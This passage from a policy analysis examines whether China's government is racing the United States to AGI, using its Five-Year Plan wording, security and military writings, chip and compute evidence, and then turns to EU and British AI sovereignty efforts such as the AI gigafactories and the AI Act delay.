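The disagreement goes beyond the word *tongyong*. EUCLERA translates the phrase as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese contains neither "actively" nor "towards". "Towards" suggests a destination, while the original refers only to "development paths", which a government can explore for a technology it already has. An American official who relied on this translation would see a firmer commitment than the planners made.

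William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the dispute is a distraction. They told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that the computer scientist Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misunderstand the abbreviation GAI. Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that authors use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

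This is strong evidence of what Chinese scientists mean by the term, but weaker evidence of what officials mean. In 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for "innovative applications" of *tongyong* AI, which the Jamestown Foundation translates as AGI. It reports that Inner Mongolia's competition attracted more than 120 companies and Anhui's more than 300 teams. AGI did not exist in 2023, so entrants could not have built applications of it, and the organisers must have meant general-purpose AI.

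The plan's next sentence also supports the general-purpose reading, because it promotes both *tongyong* large models and models for particular industries, and here *tongyong* can only mean "general-purpose". But Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose models by 2026, so a plan only to explore how to develop them would be slightly odd. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who is also in DigiChina's collection, reads the same passage as a reference to AGI.

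The ambiguity also affects claims about how China's policy has changed. Trivium China calls the passage the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the 2017 plan already listed "data-driven *tongyong* AI mathematical models and theory" as a research topic, so either China has had an AGI goal since 2017 or the term is too vague to show that it has one in 2026. The stronger reading can spread quickly, as in a forum post headed *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter there suggested "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as the better translation and got the reply "Certainly changes things."

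The most reasonable translation is probably "general AI", which keeps the ambiguity. Even if the planners meant AGI, a promise to explore ways of developing it is a small commitment compared with a target of 90% adoption.

### Whether Beijing quietly wants AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argues that AGI is nevertheless central to the Chinese Communist Party's strategy. It says Beijing is pursuing widespread use of AI for growth and political support, and at the same time frontier research that could give the party control of AGI. If so, Beijing's attention to applications is not evidence against an AGI goal.

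Its best evidence concerns institutions, and it shows that parts of the Chinese state support research whose goal is AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is trying to build agents with people's core mental abilities. The city's 2023 policies offered help with compute and data and proposed "exploring new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which belongs to the central government, set up a general AI software centre in 2024.

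The argument is weaker about national leaders. Jamestown Foundation writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and it treats targets for smart devices and software agents in 2025 as a form of "applied AGI". If a leader's silence about AGI and his support for smart devices both count as evidence that he wants AGI, it is hard to see what evidence could show that he doesn't.

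Transformer, by contrast, reports that China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article for the Communist Party's newspaper. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Graham Webster of Stanford University sees little sign in China of the American idea that one laboratory will cross a frontier and begin a new era.

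Some Chinese experts describe a race to spread AI. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a network security conference in January 2026 that AI competition between countries was a marathon with a blurred finishing line. He said the winner would be the country that spread AI most efficiently, whether or not it had made the breakthrough (Ma, 2026, in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*). China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, wrote that competition had moved from the performance of individual models to whole industries. Neither speaks for the leadership, but both views are consistent with its published targets.

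Most of this evidence suggests that China's leaders want AI used throughout the economy and fund some AGI research in case it succeeds. They could change their minds quickly. Similarly, Britain, France and the United States have funded nuclear fusion research for decades without organising their economies around it, and would presumably spend far more if a reactor suddenly worked.

### The Ministry of State Security

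The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published two long articles in 2026 that relate to AI. They are among the closest Chinese equivalents of the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment.

The first appeared in April in Qiushi, the party's leading theoretical journal. In machine translation, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026) says that technological competition between great powers has reached its most intense period of "close-quarters combat", and calls high technology the front line and main battlefield of international competition. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists this contest as one of six kinds of threat in the article, alongside others such as separatism, terrorism and espionage. No other senior Chinese official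 cited here comes closer to the American language of an AI arms race, though Chen was writing about technology in general.

His second article, on 13 September, was entirely about AI. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces much of it, including the six risks he listed:

- "Hostile forces" could use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten China's political system.
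- AI is making cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI.
- Foreign spies can use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users give secrets away by entering sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- Countries with a lead in AI use national security as a reason to restrict exports, monopolise standards and keep their models closed.
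- Opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions could undermine public trust and leave the law behind.
- AI is changing warfare, and whichever side senses, judges and strikes more precisely will control the battlefield.

None of Chen's six headings concerns a rival reaching AGI first, or people losing control of an AI. A security minister who believed in a race to AGI would probably have included the first of these dangers. His first concern is the party's hold on power, which Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, also emphasised. The fourth risk comes closest to the fear of a dominant rival, but there Chen complains that other countries stop China from buying and developing technology.

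Chen's remarks about Mythos may matter more in the long run. He saw the model, which also led the White House to test frontier models, as a serious danger to China's essential infrastructure. A government can be content to stay a few months behind while the leading models mostly write text and code, but it has much more reason to worry about the gap once those models can break into its power grid. Fear of American hacking tools could therefore push China towards frontier development even if its leaders never believe in AGI.

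Chen wanted China to seize opportunities while guarding against the worst outcomes, and he did not call for it to slow down. He urged the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The article came out as American executives were asking for a slowdown, but Syzov (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, saw no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

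The ministry already knew about most of the risks. In 2023 it warned that AI such as ChatGPT might soon "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape", Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. In July 2025 it told the public that misused AI could become a "hidden weapon", according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025).

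### "Intelligentised" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. In the first, mechanisation, an army acquires tanks, ships and aircraft. In the second, informatisation, it connects them through sensors and networks. In the third, "intelligentisation" (智能化), AI helps find targets, recommend decisions and control unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligentised warfare was on the horizon. According to Janes, a publisher of defence information, the Five-Year Plan makes the move towards it a military priority.

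Some Chinese military theorists have written of a battlefield "singularity", meaning that combat could become too fast for people to follow and commanders would have to leave more decisions to machines. In discussions of superintelligence, the word usually means the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding. Fast and reliable AI for particular military tasks might be enough to cause the battlefield version.

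Chinese officials also learn from other countries' wars. In April 2026 Chen wrote that the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown how AI could combine intelligence reports, identify targets and support operations. Chen was describing a campaign in which the United States, China's main rival, had used a commercial frontier model, Anthropic's Claude.

This is good evidence that China thinks it is in a military AI race. In its doctrine, China expects the side that uses AI faster and better to win, as the Pentagon does in its January 2026 strategy. But armies plan for the strongest opponent they might face, so China's would probably be trying to catch up with American military technology even if the government saw no wider contest over AI.

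### Proposals for global governance

China has also proposed international rules on AI. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that would hold others back. In July 2025 the government released an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

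The Five-Year Plan made the organisation a national goal. EUCLERA shows that the planners also wanted a centre for cooperation on applications and an AI platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad. Interested countries would write regulations, technical standards and ethical guidelines together. Xi returned to the subject in a July 2026 speech on building a fair global system and in proposals, including one for open-source AI, to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) lists both. Syzov reports that Xi also objected in the July speech to stretching the idea of national security.

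One interpretation is that China's leaders sincerely want to cooperate. Their own plans cover AI safety, including risk management throughout the life of an AI system and preparations for emergencies. They also negotiate with their main rival, the United States. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Many developing countries have little say in Western discussions of AI and would gain from free models and training.

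American talk of a race may weaken the people in China who want cooperation. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it illustrates how a belief in a race could spread from Washington to Beijing.

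The other interpretation is that China is competing for influence by different means. If countries adopt standards written in Shanghai and build on Chinese open models, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell them cloud services, phones and robots. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the Five-Year Plan as a way to turn technology into "geopolitical leverage" as well as growth. When China objects to exclusive groups and technological monopolies, it is also objecting to American export controls. The White House promotes exports of American AI for much the same reasons, although it talks openly about dominance.

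The two interpretations are compatible, and the proposals so far give little evidence for one over the other, because they require China to give up almost nothing. Writing shared guidelines and giving away models that companies have already released would suit both a government worried about dangerous AI and one that wanted market share. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, or to accept a binding limit on the country's most capable models, would be much better evidence of a wish to cooperate, because it would be a real sacrifice for a government that was secretly racing to AGI.

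## Whether China's spending, chips and restrictions show a race

China's government behaves as if it is in a race to make its own AI chips and to get AI into factories, hospitals and phones. It has done much less that only a race to AGI would explain, and it has limited its companies' purchases of Nvidia chips that would have helped them train better models. But in the summer of 2026, officials began to discuss keeping China's best models away from foreigners, which a state racing to AGI might also do.

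### What the spending figures count

Comparisons of Chinese and American spending on AI often set a multi-year plan beside a one-year budget, or a fund for many industries beside spending on data centres. Three of the figures below come from congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. The largest Chinese figure comes from China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report.

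| Amount | Who plans to spend it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Investment in 2026, mostly but not only in AI data centres |
| $53 billion | Alibaba | AI and cloud computing over three years |
| $138 billion | A Chinese state venture capital fund | Start-ups in robotics, AI and other new technologies over about 20 years, including money from local governments and private investors |
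| $560 billion | China as a whole | All information infrastructure, a category that takes in telecoms networks as well as data centres |

Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies will spend an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba is one of China's largest AI investors, so its domestic rivals cannot make up much of the difference.

Government money narrows the gap, but nobody publishes a reliable total for it. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would invest between $84 billion and $98 billion in AI that year, about $56 billion of it from the government. Even $98 billion is only a little more than the roughly $80 billion Chan gives for Microsoft alone. The Chinese government pays for a larger share of its country's AI than the US government does, so its spending choices are better evidence of its beliefs than the US budget is of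 Washington's.

### How much compute China has, and who holds it

Money is an imperfect measure, because land, labour and electricity are cheap in China while good chips are scarce. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, measured one large Chinese site more directly for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on Huawei's buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. A building can use only as much power as its cooling can remove as heat, so they estimated from the count that four of the buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computers.

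They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Three of the buildings were running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so Horinger had roughly the compute of 81,000 H100s. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

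Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if their figure for that site is right. They found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Chinese state media prefer to report growth. According to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years and reached 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, about what an H100 performs on 16-bit numbers. If the official figure also counts 16-bit operations, the whole region has as much compute as about 367,000 H100s, or a third of Colossus 2.

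A state racing to AGI would probably concentrate its chips, and China has not visibly done so. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August, Huawei's flagship site, Horinger, held only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this was technically plausible. If it was, Beijing has let Meituan keep nearly half as many chips as Huawei has at Horinger.

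China's government has a plan for a national computing network, which the head of the National Data Administration describes as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, according to *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026). Chan sees no sign that Beijing is taking data centres away from Alibaba or Tencent. The new Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go, mainly to prevent waste. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that local officials had been building them to meet targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or anyone needed them.

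Some smaller efforts do pool compute for general AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between someone who believes China is racing and a sceptic, mentions initiatives in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong. It also mentions ministry projects on AGI with only 1,024 AI chips, half the number DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

### Making chips and refusing Nvidia's

China's chipmaking programme is the Chinese programme that most resembles the Manhattan Project, a comparison Chan makes in his testimony. He says American restrictions made the programme urgent. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but made it a priority after the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its chips, and again after the export controls of 2022 and 2023.

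Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in the country, and about half of those came from Huawei. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. But Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They use older machines that need several passes to make the same pattern, which raises costs and ruins more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

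Memory also limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of the fast memory AI chips need is 73 times what Huawei can use in 2026, and will still be 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Despite this problem, Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying foreign chips. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Financial Times. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that some sites under construction had to remove foreign ones.

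When Washington then agreed to sell the much more powerful H200, Beijing hesitated. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from the chip in China and did not know whether the Chinese government would let it in. In mid-2026 a reader commented on the Asia Society's website that the ten approved buyers had still received no H200s because Beijing had told them to wait. The comment is poor evidence by itself, but it fits Nvidia's statement and Chan's account.

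By refusing the H200s, Beijing gave up compute in the short term to protect the market for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. American limits on sales might have kept the number well below three million, so the loss may have been smaller.

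### Limits on people and models

China has also tried to keep its AI experts and their knowledge at home. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief at America's request in 2018. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report described a general ban on travel.

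Until 2026 China put far fewer limits on the models themselves. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others released the weights of their best models, so American companies could download and study them. But by July 2026 officials had spent a month discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) adds that the possible limits covered unreleased models, and that the talks followed other steps to keep Chinese AI in the country.

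The companies may not have felt much pressure. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that leaders of Chinese AI companies at a Shanghai conference that month said the government had not pushed them to close their models, and that Xi Jinping again praised open-source AI there. The executives would have had reason to play down such pressure in public, and Asia Society's analysts doubted that support for open models would last as long as the companies expected.

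### The case that China is not racing to AGI

In February 2026, Chan argued that a government sprinting to AGI would import as many H200s as possible, take control of the country's compute and stop companies from giving away their best models. China was doing none of these things.

He also offers three reasons why China's leaders might not want to race. First, many Chinese experts doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI soon, and the company leaders who talk about AGI rarely give the short timelines common in America. Second, they don't expect the winner to take everything. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference that "once a technical path is validated, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate" it, as they had with electric cars. If that is right, China would lose little by coming second. Third, officials treat AI as a general-purpose technology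 like electricity or the internet, and no country won a race for those.

Matt Sheehan describes officials with a five-year horizon. They would be more interested in diagnostic software for hospitals than in an AI system that might transform the world at an unknown date.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a similar argument in The Wire China in 2025. They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also pointed to a law of April 2025 that promised private companies stronger rights, which suggests that Beijing was not about to take control of the leading ones.

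Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review the same year, argued that China's leading AI developers were all civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces. This is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic are also civilian companies, and people who believe in an American race to AGI think those companies are competing in it.

Rendall and colleagues published the most recent academic version of the case in October 2026. Their paper is mainly about three dangers of a race: a country could lose it, it could lead to war, or humans could lose control of the superintelligence that won it. They write that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of such a race.

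But they did no new research on Chinese policy and rely on analysts such as Triolo and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Several of these writers draw on one another and on the same few plans and speeches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The case that it is

China's government may badly want AGI but lack the chips to pursue it. In that case, its small data centres reflect a lack of means and are not evidence about its aims. Its refusal of Nvidia's chips could also be part of a race. Leaders who expected AGI in the mid-2030s would want a secure supply of Chinese chips by then, because Washington could cut off foreign chips when China needed them most.

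China may also be pursuing AGI by a different route. Qian finds in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from AI that improves by acting in the physical world, rather than from software that rewrites itself in a data centre. The AI would learn to predict how the world will respond, act in it through robots, and use the results to improve. This approach depends more on factories and robots, which China has in abundance, and less on the newest chips. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who holds a similar view, briefed Xi and the Politburo in April 2025. On this reading, the state supports robotics partly as a way to reach AGI.

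Qian adds that Chinese laboratories already do work that Americans would recognise as a step towards self-improving AI, though the laboratories don't call it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system fed records of its own work back into training and had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. An analyst who searched official documents for "AGI" would miss both. Qian still concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

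Company leaders speak much more openly about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", and the heads of Z.ai and Moonshot have described similar goals. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, calling AGI a certainty and saying AI would go on to become a superintelligence that could repeatedly improve itself. Company leaders also have some access to China's top leaders. Xi met Liang in 2025, and the premier invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting in early 2026.

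According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state builds computing centres and funds research, while companies are expected to make the breakthroughs. The foundation takes Wu's speech as a sign that the "Party-state" considers AGI attainable and necessary. But Wu runs a company that sells cloud computing, so he had a commercial interest in talking about limitless demand for AI. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles, which suggests that people in business use the term loosely.

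Local governments and security analysts provide some further support. Beijing has policies on general AI, and there is an institute for it in Chongqing. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that Wuhan's practice of exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's progress towards general AI. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that China and the United States "almost certainly" both see leadership in the race to AGI as critical to their security.

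A secret programme would not appear in any of the public evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that even the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information about the customers. Satellite images can show how many cooling towers there are at Horinger, but not whether the chips there are recommending videos or training a frontier model. Chan argues that a government hiding such a programme would probably stop its most famous founders from talking about AGI in public.

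### Which view the evidence favours

Evidence supports a view to the extent that it would be more likely if the view were true than if it were false. In the table, "slightly" means less than twice as likely, "moderately" means two to four times as likely, and "strongly" means more than four times as likely. The ratings are rough judgements and apply only to a race to AGI.

| Evidence | Favours | Main reason |
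|---|---|---|
| Far less spending and compute than the United States | No race, slightly | A shortage of chips and capital would limit both in either case |
| Limits on buying Nvidia chips | No race, strongly | Beijing gave up compute that its companies wanted |
| Chips spread among many companies | No race, moderately | The state could pool them and has not |
| Open release of the best models until mid-2026 | No race, moderately | It gave rivals China's best work |
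| National effort to make chips | Neither | China would need chips in any of the three contests |
| Travel warnings for AI staff | A race, slightly | Trade secrets and fear of arrest are also good reasons |
| Founders who want AGI | A race, slightly | They speak for companies and need investors |
| Local AGI policies | A race, slightly | Most offer the usual support for ordinary AI |
| State-backed work on self-improving AI | A race, slightly | It is useful to anyone who develops software |
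| No sign of a secret project | No race, slightly | Observers could miss one that was spread over many sites |
| Talks on restricting foreign access to models | A race, moderately | Officials may only fear foreign hackers, and have yet to act |

Multiplying these ratings together would be a mistake, because several items have the same cause. For instance, the chip shortage helps to explain both the low spending and the small data centres.

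China's limits on Nvidia chips deserve the most weight because they are the clearest case of China giving up compute. A government that expected AGI within three or four years, and permanent defeat for whoever came second, would be unlikely to have turned down its best chance of more compute to help Huawei's sales. The limits are much weaker evidence against a belief in a slower race that China could win in the 2030s. The founders' goals and the robotics programmes are more relevant to that possibility, but they would also exist in a country that simply wanted profitable companies and more workers in its factories.

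The evidence up to mid-2026 was several times more likely if China was not racing to AGI than if it was. The talks in July weaken the case against a race, but the evidence still favors it. They concern the third of Chan's tests, and China's conduct does not seem to have changed on the other two, chip imports and control of compute.

### Whether American belief could start a Chinese race

Triolo called the idea of a race to AGI a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2025. Even if Chinese officials doubt that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others, they can see that Washington is restricting China's access to chips partly because US officials believe it, and they may decide that holding back is too risky.

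Each government might then give most of its country's compute to one or two companies. China could do this because its main planning agency approves AI data centres. The chosen companies would become targets for the other side, and cooperation on safety would get harder. Triolo's greatest worry was Taiwan, which makes the most advanced American chips. He thought that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise have considered.

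Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel forced to race if the American account becomes widely accepted. They suggest Washington could lower the risk by sharing its AI safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

Washington restricted China's access to chips partly to slow Chinese AI, and Chinese leaders responded with an all-out effort to replace American technology. This shows that American policy can produce the rival it was meant to hold back. But Chinese leaders would have wanted to replace the lost supplies whatever they thought of AGI, so their response doesn't show that they have adopted American beliefs.

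The July 2026 talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models come closer to showing a race. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, noted that such limits would mirror those of the US government, which had just kept most Anthropic and OpenAI customers from using the companies' new models. The Straits Times reports that concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened Beijing's wish to protect its own.

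This is some evidence that the two governments are starting to copy each other. But the state security minister's warning about Mythos suggests that Beijing fears American hacking tools more than American speeches about AGI.

A Chinese race might also be hard to recognise. Qian expects that if Beijing ever decides to race, it will not rush to build the software superintelligence that American companies have in mind. It might spend much of the money on robots and the data they collect, so American analysts watching for one enormous data centre could miss the start.

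## Europe, Britain and other governments behind the two leaders

Governments outside the United States and China often say they are in a global AI race, but they spend most of their AI money on reducing their dependence on the two leaders. They call this aim sovereignty. They can achieve it without overtaking anyone, as long as they have AI that is good enough for their purposes and that no foreign government or company can switch off.

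### Where the idea came from

Ian Hogarth's *AI Nationalism*, a June 2018 essay, made the idea widely known. Hogarth, a British technology investor, predicted that governments would come to see AI as decisive for wealth and war and would protect their own AI companies. He listed nine measures they could take, from research grants, which were already common, to blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies. He expected governments to use more of the drastic ones. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale and whether it should buy the company back.

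He worried about dependence. He quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected countries that could not tax American or Chinese AI companies to become economically dependent on whichever country supplied their software. Matt Clifford highlighted the essay's idea of "AI client states" that week in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. The Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead* also treats 2018 as the year when politicians and armed forces took up the subject.

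Hogarth borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power over others. He did not want every country to try to dominate, but he thought "AI Patriotism" would be good for smaller countries in the short term. In the long term, he hoped a non-profit global organisation would run AI as a public good.

Hogarth's essay is out of date on compute. He thought Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could compete head to head with the United States and China, because the leading companies were spending only hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. In 2026 four American companies are investing about $650 billion, mostly in AI data centres. A medium-sized country might have hoped to lead in 2018, but it can now hope for independence at most.

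### The European Union's computing centres

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was "far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". She went on to say that Europe should focus on getting industry to use AI, where it could "truly lead the race" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). Without that context, her earlier remarks can sound like a bid to overtake the United States.

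She also mentioned that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, but she did not propose that Europe should build such a model first. She wanted new computing centres to work like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, with researchers from all over the world and companies sharing their data. A state racing to AGI would be more likely to keep foreigners out.

She announced €200 billion, of which the EU would contribute €50 billion and companies and investors the rest, according to Fortune (2025). The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April and added strategies for industry and science in October. It introduced these by saying that "the global race to harness AI's potential" was heating up.

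The plan provides for two sizes of computing centre. The smaller ones, called AI factories, are attached to public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, is setting up 19 of them, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The EU also wants up to seven larger centres, called AI gigafactories, which companies would build and run. Each would hold at least 100,000 advanced chips and have roughly four times the computing power of the EU's largest current data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

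The EU's planned AI gigafactories would not close the gap with the United States and China, although Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) presents them as an attempt to do so. A gigafactory using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have around two and a half times the computing power of an H100, would have about a fifth of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The EU also expects to spread the sites over at least seven member states, which makes sense if the aim is to serve many users and satisfy many governments. A government that wanted to train the world's best model would put the chips together.

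The firm commitments are much smaller than the headline figure of €30 billion, of which €20 billion is supposed to come from private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction. The EU will spend up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match this. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, and another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that governments have yet to agree. With the matching money from member states, about €2 billion of public money is reasonably certain, a fifteenth of the headline figure.

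Progress has been slow:

- EuroHPC JU had planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later. It did so on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November.
- Three weeks before that deadline nobody had bid, and the Commission moved it to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).
- On 5 November the organisers gave bidders for one of the two funding options until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budgets. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) records the change.
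- At the end of November the Commission moved the deadline for the other option to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports.

The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies were not interested. Bidders for projects that cost €4 billion or more tend to wait until the last moment, and in 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest. The delays are stronger evidence about the governments, which would probably have found the money sooner if they believed that a few months could decide the contest.

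Officials justify the gigafactories mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called them "key to our technological sovereignty", according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. But the chips will be American, and the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as a follow-up to a trade deal with the United States. Open Future says American cloud companies may also become the sites' largest early customers, and the services they sell from them may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions.

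A gigafactory would still give Europe some protection. If Washington stopped exports, the installed chips would keep working, and public authorities would have a guaranteed share of them. But Europe could not buy the next generation, and after a few years its centres would be out of date.

### Why the EU postponed part of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on companies whose AI is "high-risk", meaning it is used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

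European leaders had been calling for simpler rules since the Paris summit. President Emmanuel Macron of France said there that Europe would "simplify" its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that EU leaders now cared more about competition than safety. Von der Leyen was more careful. She promised to cut red tape but defended the AI Act because it replaced 27 possible sets of national rules with one, and said safety was in the interest of business.

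In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

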